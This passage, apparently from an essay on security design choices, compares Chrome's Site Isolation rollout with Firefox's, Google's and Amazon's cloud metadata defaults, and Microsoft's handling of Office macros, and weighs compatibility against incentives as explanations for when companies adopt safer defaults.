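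Mozilla's slower progress suggests how much Google's earlier work mattered. According to the security news site The Hacker News (2021), Mozilla began a similar project for Firefox in April 2018, after Spectre, and was only beginning to introduce it to users in 2021. Google needed about six months after the disclosure because its design was nearly ready. Google took longer on phones: Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document* records that the protection arrived there in Chrome 77, and only for sites that users log in to.

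The project required almost 450,000 lines of code and increased Chrome's memory use by 9 to 13 percent. Earlier research browsers had separated websites in similar ways but did not work with enough of the web. Reis and colleagues chose a less strict form of separation than some of those browsers used, because up to 13.4 percent of page loads relied on a feature that the stricter form would have broken. They also built a filter to keep private files from reaching another site's renderer. A simple version would have blocked 20 percent of responses, but they refined it until it blocked less than 1 percent, mostly without any visible effect. After release they received about 20 bug reports, none serious enough to make them turn the protection off.

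Site Isolation also partly answers the worry that early rules guard against the wrong danger. Its designers had not foreseen Spectre, but separating different sites' data limited what any attack on a renderer could steal.

### Comparing similar cases

Cloud metadata services provide the best comparison between the incentive and compatibility explanations. Google's safer default came about eleven years before Amazon's, even though customers would have borne most of the loss at both companies. Google included its protective header in version 1, whereas Amazon had to change a service that customers' software already depended on. Compatibility therefore explains the gap better than incentives do, although two companies are a small sample and may have differed in other ways.

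These two explanations are almost impossible to separate in Microsoft's case. The company had reason to leave macros alone both because customers wanted them to keep working and because many victims of macro viruses had no way to make the company pay for the damage. The Outlook update is also consistent with both explanations, since it came after an outbreak that angered customers and raised the question of liability.

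The cases also don't show how far companies knowingly accepted a risk and how far they persuaded themselves that it was small. Either way, an outsider sees a warning followed by no action. Vaughan recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that she first took Challenger for a typical case of misconduct by managers who knew the danger. She changed her mind after reading NASA's records in the National Archives. For Office macros there is only one executive's memoir, and for most of the other systems there is no such account.
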